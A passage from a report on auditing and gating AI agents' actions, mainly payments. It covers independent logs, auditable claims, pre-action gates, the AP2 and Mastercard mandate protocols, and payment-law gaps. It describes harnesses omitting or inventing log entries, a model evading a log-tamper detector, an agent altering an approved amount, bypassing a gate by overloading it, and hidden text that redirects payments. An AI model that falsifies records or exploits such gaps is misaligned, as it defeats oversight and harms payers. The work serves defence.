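An *independent record* helped. This is a record of the same actions written by a system that the agent does not control. A separate process logged the traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started, and every file that changed. The researchers compared this record with the harness's own log. An item that appeared only in the independent record pointed to an omission, and an item that appeared only in the harness's log pointed to something invented or rewritten.

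With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text flagged none of the 84 clean logs. In an earlier test on logs in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers added more exemptions. They then had an AI model with access to the rules try to evade them. The model succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the log, and a one-line fix then blocked this.

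The detection rates come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about payments. But none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues inspected kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. For supplier payments, the bank's ledger can provide such a record. If the auditor knows about every account the agent can use, the ledger also gives the total number of payments, which is needed to calculate action coverage.

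Where no such ledger exists, the service that receives an agent's request could create one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond. The agent's operator cannot forge a receipt without the service's key, but there is no receipt if the agent never contacts a participating service. The log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of those ten would still pass every check.

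Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero because services have no incentive to issue receipts. Banks are more promising because they already keep ledgers for their own purposes.

### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

An auditor with several records still needs to know exactly what they are supposed to establish. Zhao starts with a firm that says "a person approves every external email". This is too vague to check. For a claim about an agent to be auditable, the firm must specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

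1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period covered
3. the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires that, before the email is sent, a signed-in person has approved a grant that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The revised claim is weaker than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

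The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* only if evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Zhao leaves statistical sampling aside, so a single unresolved email prevents a finding of support.

### The email case

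Zhao applies these rules to an invented teaching case with five states of evidence, labelled A to E. No agent was run, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The agent can email any address, and its approval step is switched on. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration does not record emails.

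State B also includes all three logs for one email. The authorisation server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and attachment hash match in all three logs, so this email complied. Whether the whole claim is true still depends on every other delivery in March.

State C concerns the email mentioned earlier that had a confirmation from the agent's chat interface but no matching grant. The confirmation does not count as a grant because a bug in the agent's software could produce the same entry without anyone clicking. If the server's log is complete, this one violation makes the March claim false. The records cannot establish whether the user wanted to send the email.

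State D concerns the other email mentioned earlier, for which the firm had lost the server's log. It remains undecidable.

State E shows why completeness needs a separate test. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent it, so it is undecidable too. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message.

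### Why a claim cannot be supported without outside evidence

Zhao draws three conditions from this case: an independent record must cover the actions, the authorisation must be tied to each action's details, and the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. Zhao proves that support is impossible if any one of them is missing. These conditions matter especially for agents, because an agent often writes the only record of both its actions and their approval.

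Suppose two possible versions of March would leave exactly the same records, but a claim about March is true in only one of them. A rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in one version and "contradicted" in the other, a rule that never makes a false finding must return "undecidable".

An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot use it to show that every email the agent sent in March complied. If the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log, the log would look the same as if every email had complied. A gateway's log solves this problem only if every relevant email has to pass through the gateway.

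To check authorisation, an outsider must be able to distinguish a case in which a person approved a particular recipient and attachment from one in which nobody did. If only the agent's interface records approvals, it can log the same confirmation in both cases. A grant that just permits the agent to "send email" is not enough either, because it would look the same whether or not the person had approved that recipient.

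Signatures, hashes and checkpoints can reveal changes to the entries an agent submitted, but not an email it left out. A "tamper-proof" log therefore doesn't prove that a firm recorded everything.

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside systems record accurately. Dai and colleagues' experiment showed that harnesses can invent entries. The impossibility results still hold, because allowing invented entries only adds more versions of what happened in March that fit the same records. But a finding that the agent violated a rule is less secure if it rests on the agent's log alone, because the log might describe an email that nobody sent.

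The conditions also make a claim much easier to disprove than to support, because one confirmed violation contradicts it, while support requires evidence about every action. Even then, the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because someone may have missed a route around the gateway. For supplier payments, an auditor would want to match every debit in the bank's ledger to a grant that names the payee and amount, then look for accounts outside that ledger.

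### What an auditor can recover when logs are missing

*aiAuthZ* deliberately erases the encrypted contents of entries at the end of a retention period but keeps their hashes and the decisions. An auditor can still verify the chain, and an added entry records the deletion so that it can be distinguished from tampering. But the auditor can no longer check a rule that depends on an erased amount. Similarly, if the company loses the events in an anchored log, the hash on the blockchain proves that the log existed but cannot restore its contents.

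Sometimes the only surviving record is the text that agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes *implicit execution tracing*, a method that can show which agent wrote each part from a signal hidden in the text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. The shift is too small to notice in a sentence but leaves a statistical pattern over a longer passage. An auditor with all the keys scores the text against each one, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each stretch to an agent.

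The method was 82% to 87% accurate, sometimes only slightly better than simpler watermarks. With four agents, one of those watermarks reached 83% to 84%.

The much lower score of 22% to 24% without agent identifiers is for a different task, naming the agent responsible for a failure. Even with identifiers, the same analysis methods named the right agent only 33% to 54% of the time. The signal therefore recovered about half of the accuracy possible with identifiers, but an auditor who relied on it to assign blame would be wrong more than three times out of four.

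Every agent has to cooperate by adding the signal as it writes, and heavy rewriting gradually removes it. Nian, Cao and colleagues do not address attackers who forge or suppress the signal. They point out that recovering authorship also cannot repair a tampered record or show whether an action followed a policy. A bank transfer contains too little text to carry the signal, so if the agent's payment log is lost, the auditor has to rely on the bank's ledger and the server's record of grants.

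## How can an action be blocked until its record exists?

A bank's ledger reveals an unrecorded payment only after the money has left. To prevent unrecorded payments, the deployer has to put a gate between the agent and the bank and leave the agent no other way to pay. The gate is ordinary software that runs outside the agent and applies fixed rules.

### From proposal to outcome

Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier $8,400 for an invoice.

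1. The agent proposes the payment by sending the gate the payee, account number, amount and invoice number.
2. The gate reads these arguments. It ignores any label the agent adds, because an attacker might have tricked the agent into calling a transfer to a new account routine.
3. It checks authority, meaning that the agent has a valid grant covering this payee and amount. In agent payments, this can include checking a mandate.
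4. It checks policy, such as the daily spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and whether the company has already paid the invoice.
5. It writes an *intent record* with a unique identifier for the payment, the arguments, the version of the rules and its decision. It then waits until the database confirms that the record is safely stored.
6. It allows the payment, blocks it or refers it to a person, whose answer it also records before anything else happens.
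7. If the payment goes ahead, the gate sends it to the bank and writes an *outcome record* with the bank's response.

The gate controls only the actions that pass through it. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes a system that can connect to an agent in two ways. In one, a proxy sits between the agent and the tool and never calls the tool after a refusal. In the other, the agent's own software requests permission first but can still act if refused. For payments, it is safer to give the bank credential only to the gate. Companies do not always do this. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product, using service accounts with far broader permissions than any single task needed.

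Referring an action to a person is a weak safeguard if the agent can change the action after requesting approval. Arslan found that Janus, which had passed its own audit, tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, not to the step's contents. An agent waiting for approval of a payment of 100 could change the amount to 1,000,000, and the approval would still count. The first fix left five other ways to get the same result. The gate therefore has to require new approval if any of the approved arguments change.

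Arslan also tested Janus on 50 invented loan applications with a lending limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions left out the limit, it approved six applications above it. Janus blocked all six payments, which an ungated agent made. Arslan points out that a simple check of the amount would have had the same effect. When the instructions included the limit, neither version paid a loan above it. Janus added a signed account of each refusal that an auditor could check later.

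The gate could not check whether the declared amount was correct. Text hidden in one application led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000. In a further test, Arslan replaced the model's lending decision with automatic approval, and Janus paid the €4,000 because it was under the limit.

### Why each action needs two records

If the gate wrote its only record after the payment, a crash between the two would leave the payment unrecorded. If it wrote only the intent record, an auditor would know the gate's decision but not what the bank did.

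In 70 runs of Shaw's tests, nearly all with a deliberately caused fault, Oathpost received 155,946 requests. Every decision it returned had exactly one record, but 287 recorded decisions never reached the software that had asked for them, and another 4,548 arrived after that software's two-second deadline.

An outcome record also has to specify what it confirms. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an attempted action, an accepted call, a committed effect and a verified effect. For a supplier payment, these would mean that the gate sent the instruction, the bank acknowledged it, the money moved, and someone checked the transfer against the invoice. A record marked "success" when the bank acknowledges the instruction may describe a transfer that the bank later rejects.

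When an intent record has no matching outcome, the gate has to *reconcile* the record by using the payment's identifier to check with the bank whether the payment was made. It should not retry the payment before checking, since the bank may already have paid.

| Gate's records | Bank's answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, no outcome | The payment was made | Add the missing outcome and do not pay again |
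| Intent, no outcome | The payment was not made and can no longer go through | Record the failure, then retry with the same identifier |
| Intent, no outcome | No answer, or still processing | Keep the payment pending |
| No intent | A payment was made from the agent's account | Look for a lost record or a route around the gate |

Xu (2026) tested the value of this step in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by replaying 96 saved model responses against a small test database, interrupting the actions in ten ways, and keeping a separate count of what the database actually did. In 200 cases involving a crash or a repeated request, the full system never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler systems carried out an action twice in 117 cases.

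The full system gave each action a fixed identifier, and the database ignored repeats of an identifier it had already seen, a property called *idempotency*. Xu then switched off reconciliation and left the identifiers in place. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the system could not tell whether the action had happened. After such a crash, a company without reconciliation would not pay its supplier twice, but it would not know whether it had paid. With reconciliation on, the system could tell every time.

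Xu wrote both the system and the test database, so these results assume a database built to work with the system. A deployer would need a bank that recognises repeated identifiers and answers queries about them.

### What the Aegis test supports

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. The gate extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and checks it against 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It then applies the deployer's policies. It blocks calls that break a policy, holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes for a reviewer, and allows the rest.

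Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

The delay is the most useful of these results. Language models often take one to thirty seconds to respond, so a few more milliseconds hardly matter. However, Yuan and colleagues ran everything locally, and a gate in another data centre would be slower. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's developers, treat the results as evidence that such gates are feasible and call for independent replication.

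The 48 blocked attacks are much weaker evidence. Even if they were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that missed 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 48. But they came from published techniques of the kind Aegis's patterns are designed to match, so they provide little evidence about new ones. The patterns cover threats such as malicious database commands and attempts to read password files. None of them would detect a forged invoice with a valid bank account number, so a payments team would need its own policies to catch one.

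Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain, but according to Arslan it does not hold an action until the record is durably stored. Janus does hold the action, with a median delay of 5.4 milliseconds for one action at a time and 13.5 milliseconds for eight at once. With 256 at once, the median rose to 66 milliseconds. Nearly all of that time was spent reading the log, and checking the rules took at most 0.02 milliseconds.

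### What false alarms and record-keeping cost

A company whose agents take 50,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, would get about 600 false alarms a day at Aegis's rate of 1.2%. If a person spent four minutes on each, reviewing them would take 40 hours, or a full working day for five people. Aegis's rate was measured on only 500 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, or 250 to 1,300 false alarms a day.

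Five reviewers would not be enough in practice. With 600 alarms over an eight-hour day, one arrives every 48 seconds on average. At four minutes per review, five people would be busy all the time, and a queue would build up whenever several alarms arrived close together. Under Aegis's five-minute limit, a call that takes four minutes to review can wait only one minute for a reviewer.

The actual false-alarm rate could be very different for a payment agent. All six of Aegis's false alarms were legitimate database queries that used "OR" in a way that resembled an attack, and Yuan and colleagues say that deployers can adjust the rules for a particular tool. *Parallax* (2026) shows the danger of making rules stricter. At its default setting, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. At its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate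 actions. At that rate, an agent taking 50,000 legitimate actions a day would trigger 18,000 false alarms daily.

Storing a record before each action also limits how fast agents can work. In a test on a laptop, Shaw measured about 58 decisions per second for one customer organisation before delays became long. The company in this example needs fewer than two per second, even if all its actions fall within eight hours. But when Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database and kept sending 30 requests per second, only about one decision per second got through. A distant or overloaded database could therefore become a bottleneck even at modest volumes.

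Xu's full system, which also handled reconciliation and sealed evidence, ran at about one-seventh the speed of a system with no such protections. Xu did not measure how much each part contributed to the slowdown.

### Stopping or continuing when recording fails

If every action must wait for its record, the agent cannot act while the record store is down. A store that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. For an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day, spread evenly, this would delay about 1,500 actions a month. The gate may also depend on other services. Oathpost uses a database, a cache and a policy engine. If each were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, their combined downtime would be about 130 minutes a month.

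Oathpost lets the deployer choose, for each role an agent plays, what happens when an action lacks the normal record. A *fail-closed* role refuses the action, while a *fail-open* role allows it and saves a marker on the agent's own machine noting that the action ran without a decision. In Shaw's test of this feature, no action by a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval, and every action by a fail-open role left either a decision or a marker. Oathpost is fail-open by default, so a deployer that wants the stricter behaviour has to switch it on.

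The choice should depend on what happens if the action waits and on whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | If it waits | If it goes ahead unrecorded | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice due next week | Little harm | The money may be hard to recover | Stop |
| Freezing a card after a suspected theft | The thief can keep spending | The bank can unfreeze the card | Continue and leave a marker |
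| Enrolling a patient in a trial | The patient joins later | The patient may receive a drug without proof of eligibility | Stop |
| Warning a doctor about a dangerous reaction | Treatment may come too late | The doctor may get a false or duplicate warning | Continue and leave a marker |
| Settling a routine insurance claim | The claimant waits | The insurer may have to reclaim an overpayment | Stop |
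| Paying for a hotel after a house fire | A family may have nowhere to sleep | The insurer may overpay by a small amount | Pass to a person, or continue up to a small limit |

So within each industry, some actions should stop and others should continue. In Janus, the deployer sorts actions in advance by whether they can be reversed, compensated for by a second action such as a refund, or held back until approved. In one test, five loans had already been paid out when a later step failed, and all five were refunded. But the test used invented borrowers, and a real borrower might already have spent the money.

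Fail-open settings could also let an attacker or a malfunctioning agent bypass the gate by overloading it. Each Oathpost server process accepts at most 64 requests at once and rejects the rest. The agent's software treats these rejections as an outage and, in a fail-open role, eventually lets the action run. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore send so many requests that its own actions get through. The bank or the tool could limit the damage by enforcing a fixed cap on the number and value of actions during an outage.

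Stopping does not help if the record fails after the action. Xu's system stored its detailed evidence after sending the action, and did not mark the action complete without that evidence. When Xu made that storage fail, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved. The deployer has to check each unresolved action with the target, and a long outage could leave thousands of them.

### What automated trading learned about limits

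Financial firms faced a similar problem when software began to send orders to stock exchanges faster than people could check them. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, under which brokers with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The broker generally has to control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose software sends the orders.

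The trading firm Knight Capital lacked effective limits when its order system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted sales, and lost more than $460 million.

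Knight had records of the problem as it developed. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not act on them. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but relied on people to notice them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexpected trades, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders.

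A working pre-trade limit would have rejected further orders once the account reached $2 million, without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong. The records could only help staff diagnose the fault and later help the SEC reconstruct it. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which have applied since 2018, require both kinds of protection. Trading firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Orders must carry an identifier for the algorithm responsible, and high-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of every order, including cancelled ones. A firm may override a block only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. A gate for AI agents could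 use the same procedure when it wrongly blocks an action.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* cites work by Rashie and Rashi, who turned Rule 15c3-5 and other financial rules into formal conditions, so that software can prove an agent's action meets them.

Trading limits work well because the potential loss grows with numbers the gate can read, such as price and quantity. The same is true of supplier payments, although a forged invoice for less than the limit would still get through. It is much less true of clinical trials. A cap on the number of enrolments would not catch an ineligible patient, who counts the same as an eligible one, so the gate would have to check the patient's medical facts.

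## What do the parties to an agent's payment check?

A merchant or a bank can rely on a deployer's gate only if it trusts the deployer. In payments, merchants and banks can also run their own checks and refuse the transaction. Two published specifications describe these checks in detail: the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released in March 2026. Both require an agent to present a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the user authorised, before it can complete a purchase.

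AP2's first version dealt mainly with purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases an agent makes while the user is away, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups will continue to standardise it.

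### Roles and mandates in AP2

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Job | May it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and makes the purchase | Yes |
| Trusted surface, such as a confirmation screen in a wallet app | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent | No |
| Merchant | Provides the order, sets its price and completes it | Yes, except for its checks |
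| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a payment credential to an authorised agent | Yes, except for its checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes, except for its checks |

AP2 treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker, so ordinary deterministic code has to carry out each check.

A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The credential provider and the payment processor check it, as does any card network involved. Each mandate can be *closed*, authorising one finished order, or *open*, setting limits for an order that does not exist yet.

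To connect the two mandates, the merchant signs the finished order, and both closed mandates include the hash of that signed order. A thief could not use a stolen payment mandate for a different order, because the hashes would not match.

In *direct* mode, the user is present. The agent fills a basket, the merchant signs the order, and the trusted surface shows the user the exact items and price. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the closed mandates.

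In *autonomous* mode, the user approves open mandates and leaves. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. The open mandates contain the user's limits and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

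The merchant then issues a signed *checkout receipt* and the processor a signed *payment receipt*. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate and a success status or error code, so a refusal leaves a record too. Because the agent controls neither signer, these receipts can serve as independent records. Figuera found that services had no incentive to issue receipts for agents' requests. Merchants may have an incentive to issue these, since mandates and receipts could help them prove that a customer seeking a refund had authorised the purchase.

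### Who has to refuse, and when

AP2 requires each party to hold a particular document before it acts, and to reject the transaction if a check fails.

| Party | What it needs first | What it checks | What it does on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | A checkout mandate | The signatures are valid, the hash matches the order it signed, and the order fits every limit in the open mandate | Returns a checkout receipt with an error and does not complete the order |
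| Credential provider and card network | A payment mandate | The signatures are valid, and the amount, payee and card fit the limits | Return a payment receipt with an error and release no payment credential |
| Payment processor | A payment credential | The credential covers this particular order | Rejects the payment and returns a payment receipt with an error |

A merchant or credential provider that refuses an agent's payment can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order, which turns an autonomous purchase into a direct one. Merchants can also require the user's approval when a request is too vague for them to know whether they can meet it.

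These rules bind only the companies that adopt them. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), part of a shared format for online shopping, requires a shop to sign its prices and items and a shopping platform to supply mandates, but only after both have agreed to use the extension.

The checks are also less independent than they appear in the table, because one company may play several or even all five roles. If the company behind a shopping agent also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, only the merchant's side provides an outside check.

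Evidence of the user's consent can have the same weakness. In one of AP2's two trust models, the user's approval is signed with a credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the agent's provider shows the user the terms on its own screen and signs the mandate with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that the provider obtained consent. The provider's signature resembles the confirmation logged by the chat interface in Zhao's email case, although AP2 requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

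### Mastercard's three layers

According to Fourez's *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026), Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (version 0.1, 2026), links the user's card to the agent's purchase through a chain of signed credentials.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
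|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, user present | User's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user away | User's device | Limits on the order and payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user away | Agent | The final payment for the card network, and the final order for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

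Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next. If the user is present, the chain stops at the second layer, because the agent only forwards what the user has approved. The third layer's short lifetime limits what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The second layer is riskier, because a hijacked agent could keep shopping within the user's limits for up to 30 days.

*Selective disclosure* limits what each party learns, so the card network gets the payment details and the merchant gets the order. The user's device hashes each field together with random data, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and then signs the hashes. The agent later reveals only the fields a party needs, and that party recalculates their hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If a user has approved five shops, the shop that gets the order can confirm that it is on the list without seeing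 the other four.

This protects the user's privacy, but it may leave no single party with all the evidence. An investigator may have to collect the order from the merchant and the payment from the network, then use the shared hash to match them.

### A racket and some balls for under $300

Mastercard's example of an autonomous purchase is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Suppose the agent finds a suitable racket for $240 and balls for $15, making $255 in total.

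1. Before the agent starts shopping, the user approves a maximum of $300, Tennis Warehouse as the only shop, and a list of acceptable rackets and balls. The user's device signs these limits.
2. The agent builds the order, and Tennis Warehouse signs it.
3. The agent signs the final payment and the final order.
4. The card network checks the chain of signatures. The credential provider must have signed the first layer, the device named there must have signed the second, and the agent named in the second must have signed the third. None of them may have expired.
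5. The network checks that $255 is within the limit and that Tennis Warehouse is an approved payee.
6. Tennis Warehouse checks the chain as well. It also confirms that it is an approved shop, that the items are on the user's list, and that the hash belongs to the order it signed.
7. The payment and the order must contain the same hash, which shows that the money is for this racket and these balls.

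Every check passes. The next table changes one detail at a time.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order costs $320 | Refused | It exceeds the signed maximum |
| The agent uses another shop, still for $255 | Refused | The shop is not on the signed list |
| The user wanted a blue racket and the agent orders a red one | Usually accepted | Colour is only descriptive |
| The shop raises the racket's price to $280, making $295 in total | Accepted | The total is still under $300 |

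Mastercard's specification separates limits that a machine can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields, such as product name, brand, colour and size, which are for information only. If an agent bought the wrong colour, a person investigating a complaint could find the error by checking the mandate, but no software would have stopped the purchase.

A merchant can make colour enforceable by giving each colour its own product number. In an example from AP2's documentation, red and blue shoes have different numbers. A user who will accept only blue shoes can approve only the blue number, and the merchant's check will reject the red pair. If the merchant sells both colours under one number, the check cannot distinguish them.

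AP2 compares only the product numbers, although the mandate also includes a title for each product. If the agent wrote "blue racket" next to the red racket's number, the user would think they were approving a blue racket, but an order for the red one would pass the merchant's check.

The agent also has to turn the user's request into exact limits. AP2 requires a quantity for every item, so the agent must decide how many balls "some" means. It has to repeat its interpretation to the user, who must notice any mistake before approving. After that, the checks enforce the approved limits, whether or not they match what the user had in mind.

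Duplicate purchases are harder to prevent than overspending on one order. AP2 prohibits an agent from signing a second order under the same open mandate unless a receipt shows that the first was rejected. The agent's own software must enforce this rule. The credential provider, the network and the processor may refuse the duplicate but don't have to. For repeated purchases, the user can set a total budget, but someone then has to track what the agent has spent.

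### What both specifications leave out

Neither specification gives rules for settling disputes. AP2 explains how to check that the mandates, receipts and signed order belong together, after which they can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. It does not specify how long to keep these records, how an investigator would obtain them, or how they would decide who wins a dispute. It also does not cover how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another. Mastercard's specification excludes dispute resolution, key management, the enrolment of credential providers and compliance with particular laws.

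Both also record more about the transaction than about the choice behind it. In an example from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a user asks an agent to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but the page doesn't mention tax. If the final bill exceeds the budget, the user will want to know what the page showed, and only the agent has a record of that.

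A signed order that included the tax would help, because the merchant's total would exceed the user's limit and the payment would fail. If the hotel instead collected the tax at the front desk, the original booking could still pass every check.

Another gap is the agent's identity. AP2 is designed to constrain untrusted agents, so it leaves merchants to decide which agents to deal with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants decide. Visa announced it on 14 October 2025 and built it on an existing standard for signing web requests, according to Headless Oracle's *Architecture v1.6.4*. An agent approved by Visa signs its request to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature expires quickly and covers the website's address, so a bot that copied it could not use it at another shop.

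The merchant can therefore tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot before any purchase begins. The agent's identity does not establish that the user wanted a particular racket, so the merchant still needs a mandate. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Bank Underground, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes the broader change as a move from "know your customer" to "know your agent". *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working on a shared know-your-agent protocol with the payments company Ant International.

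### How much the protocols are in use

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 in an analysis published in August 2026. The best-known live test of Mastercard's scheme is a payment by an agent at the bank Santander in March 2026. In its blog post *Verifiable Intent*, the software company ATXP calls it the first live demonstration of the whole process, from the user's authorisation to the cleared payment. But on 5 March Fourez wrote that Mastercard would build the Verifiable Intent specification into its agent payment service "in the coming months", so the pilot may not have used the full specification.

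Some agents are already shopping before the standards are ready. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Merchants believed agents were already buying on their sites, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from a British security think tank, reports that the department store John Lewis put searches from AI agents at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Those searches don't necessarily lead to purchases, and Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that consumers still hesitate to let agents spend their money.

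Business payments may produce working rules sooner. In Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust, agents already pay approved invoices. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the card networks are using such payments to shape the rules for agents.

The networks expect users to delegate more as they gain experience. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Fourez argues that consumers have to gain confidence in agents by using them. However, the specifications contain no rule that widens an agent's limits as its record grows. They require each purchase to be checked against the current mandate, and the checks are the same for an agent with a thousand correct purchases as for a new one. To give an agent more freedom, the user has to approve a new mandate with wider limits.

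*Get In, Decide, Prove* notes that card-network rules now address purchases by agents. A dispute may therefore depend on what the agent saw and accepted. In an ordinary card dispute, the cardholder's bank can reverse the payment and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence. The merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase unless the bank had authenticated the cardholder. It is up to the networks to decide whether a valid mandate should shift the loss as authentication does, and AP2 aims only to give them evidence for that decision.

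The bank that receives the complaint may not have that evidence. At a November 2026 conference held by the US payments company The Clearing House, panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. AP2 would only partly solve this, because the merchant and the shopping agent hold the checkout mandate, and the bank would have to ask one of them for it.

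### What security researchers have found

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one of the five system designs they considered. They built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences.

They assumed that attackers could not forge signatures or swap mandates, and focused on what happens before anyone signs. Product listings, messages from other agents and the output of software tools all influence the order, and AP2's signatures don't protect them. An attacker who manipulates this material may get the agent to produce a valid mandate for a purchase the user never wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested the first version of AP2, also found that the protocol can verify that mandates are cryptographically correct, but not that the information used to write them is trustworthy.

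These tests show that the attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a commercial system. Callsign, which sells fraud-prevention software, cites controlled tests by the security company Zscaler in which hidden instructions led only 4 of 26 AI models to make payments. But a fraudster can send the same instructions to thousands of agents at almost no cost.

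AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from influencing a language model, and relies on the user's limits to cap the damage. This works well in the tennis example. A deceived agent could waste up to $300 on the wrong products from Tennis Warehouse, but the shop is real and may take them back. The cap protects a user much less if the mandate lets the agent choose the payee.

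### Who pays when a deceived agent keeps to its mandate?

RUSI describes a very small business that uses an agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details. The agent sends the money to the new account. The owner did not click on anything or approve this payment, but had authorised the agent to pay invoices of this size.

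The law in each place was written for people who pay, or for thieves who pay in their name.

| Rules | When the customer can get a refund | The difficulty with a deceived agent |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Someone without authority made a transfer from a consumer's account | The consumer gave the agent access to the account |
| UK rules on unauthorised payments | The payer did not consent | The payer may have consented in advance |
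| UK rules on authorised push payment fraud | A fraudster deceived the customer into sending money | The fraudster deceived software |
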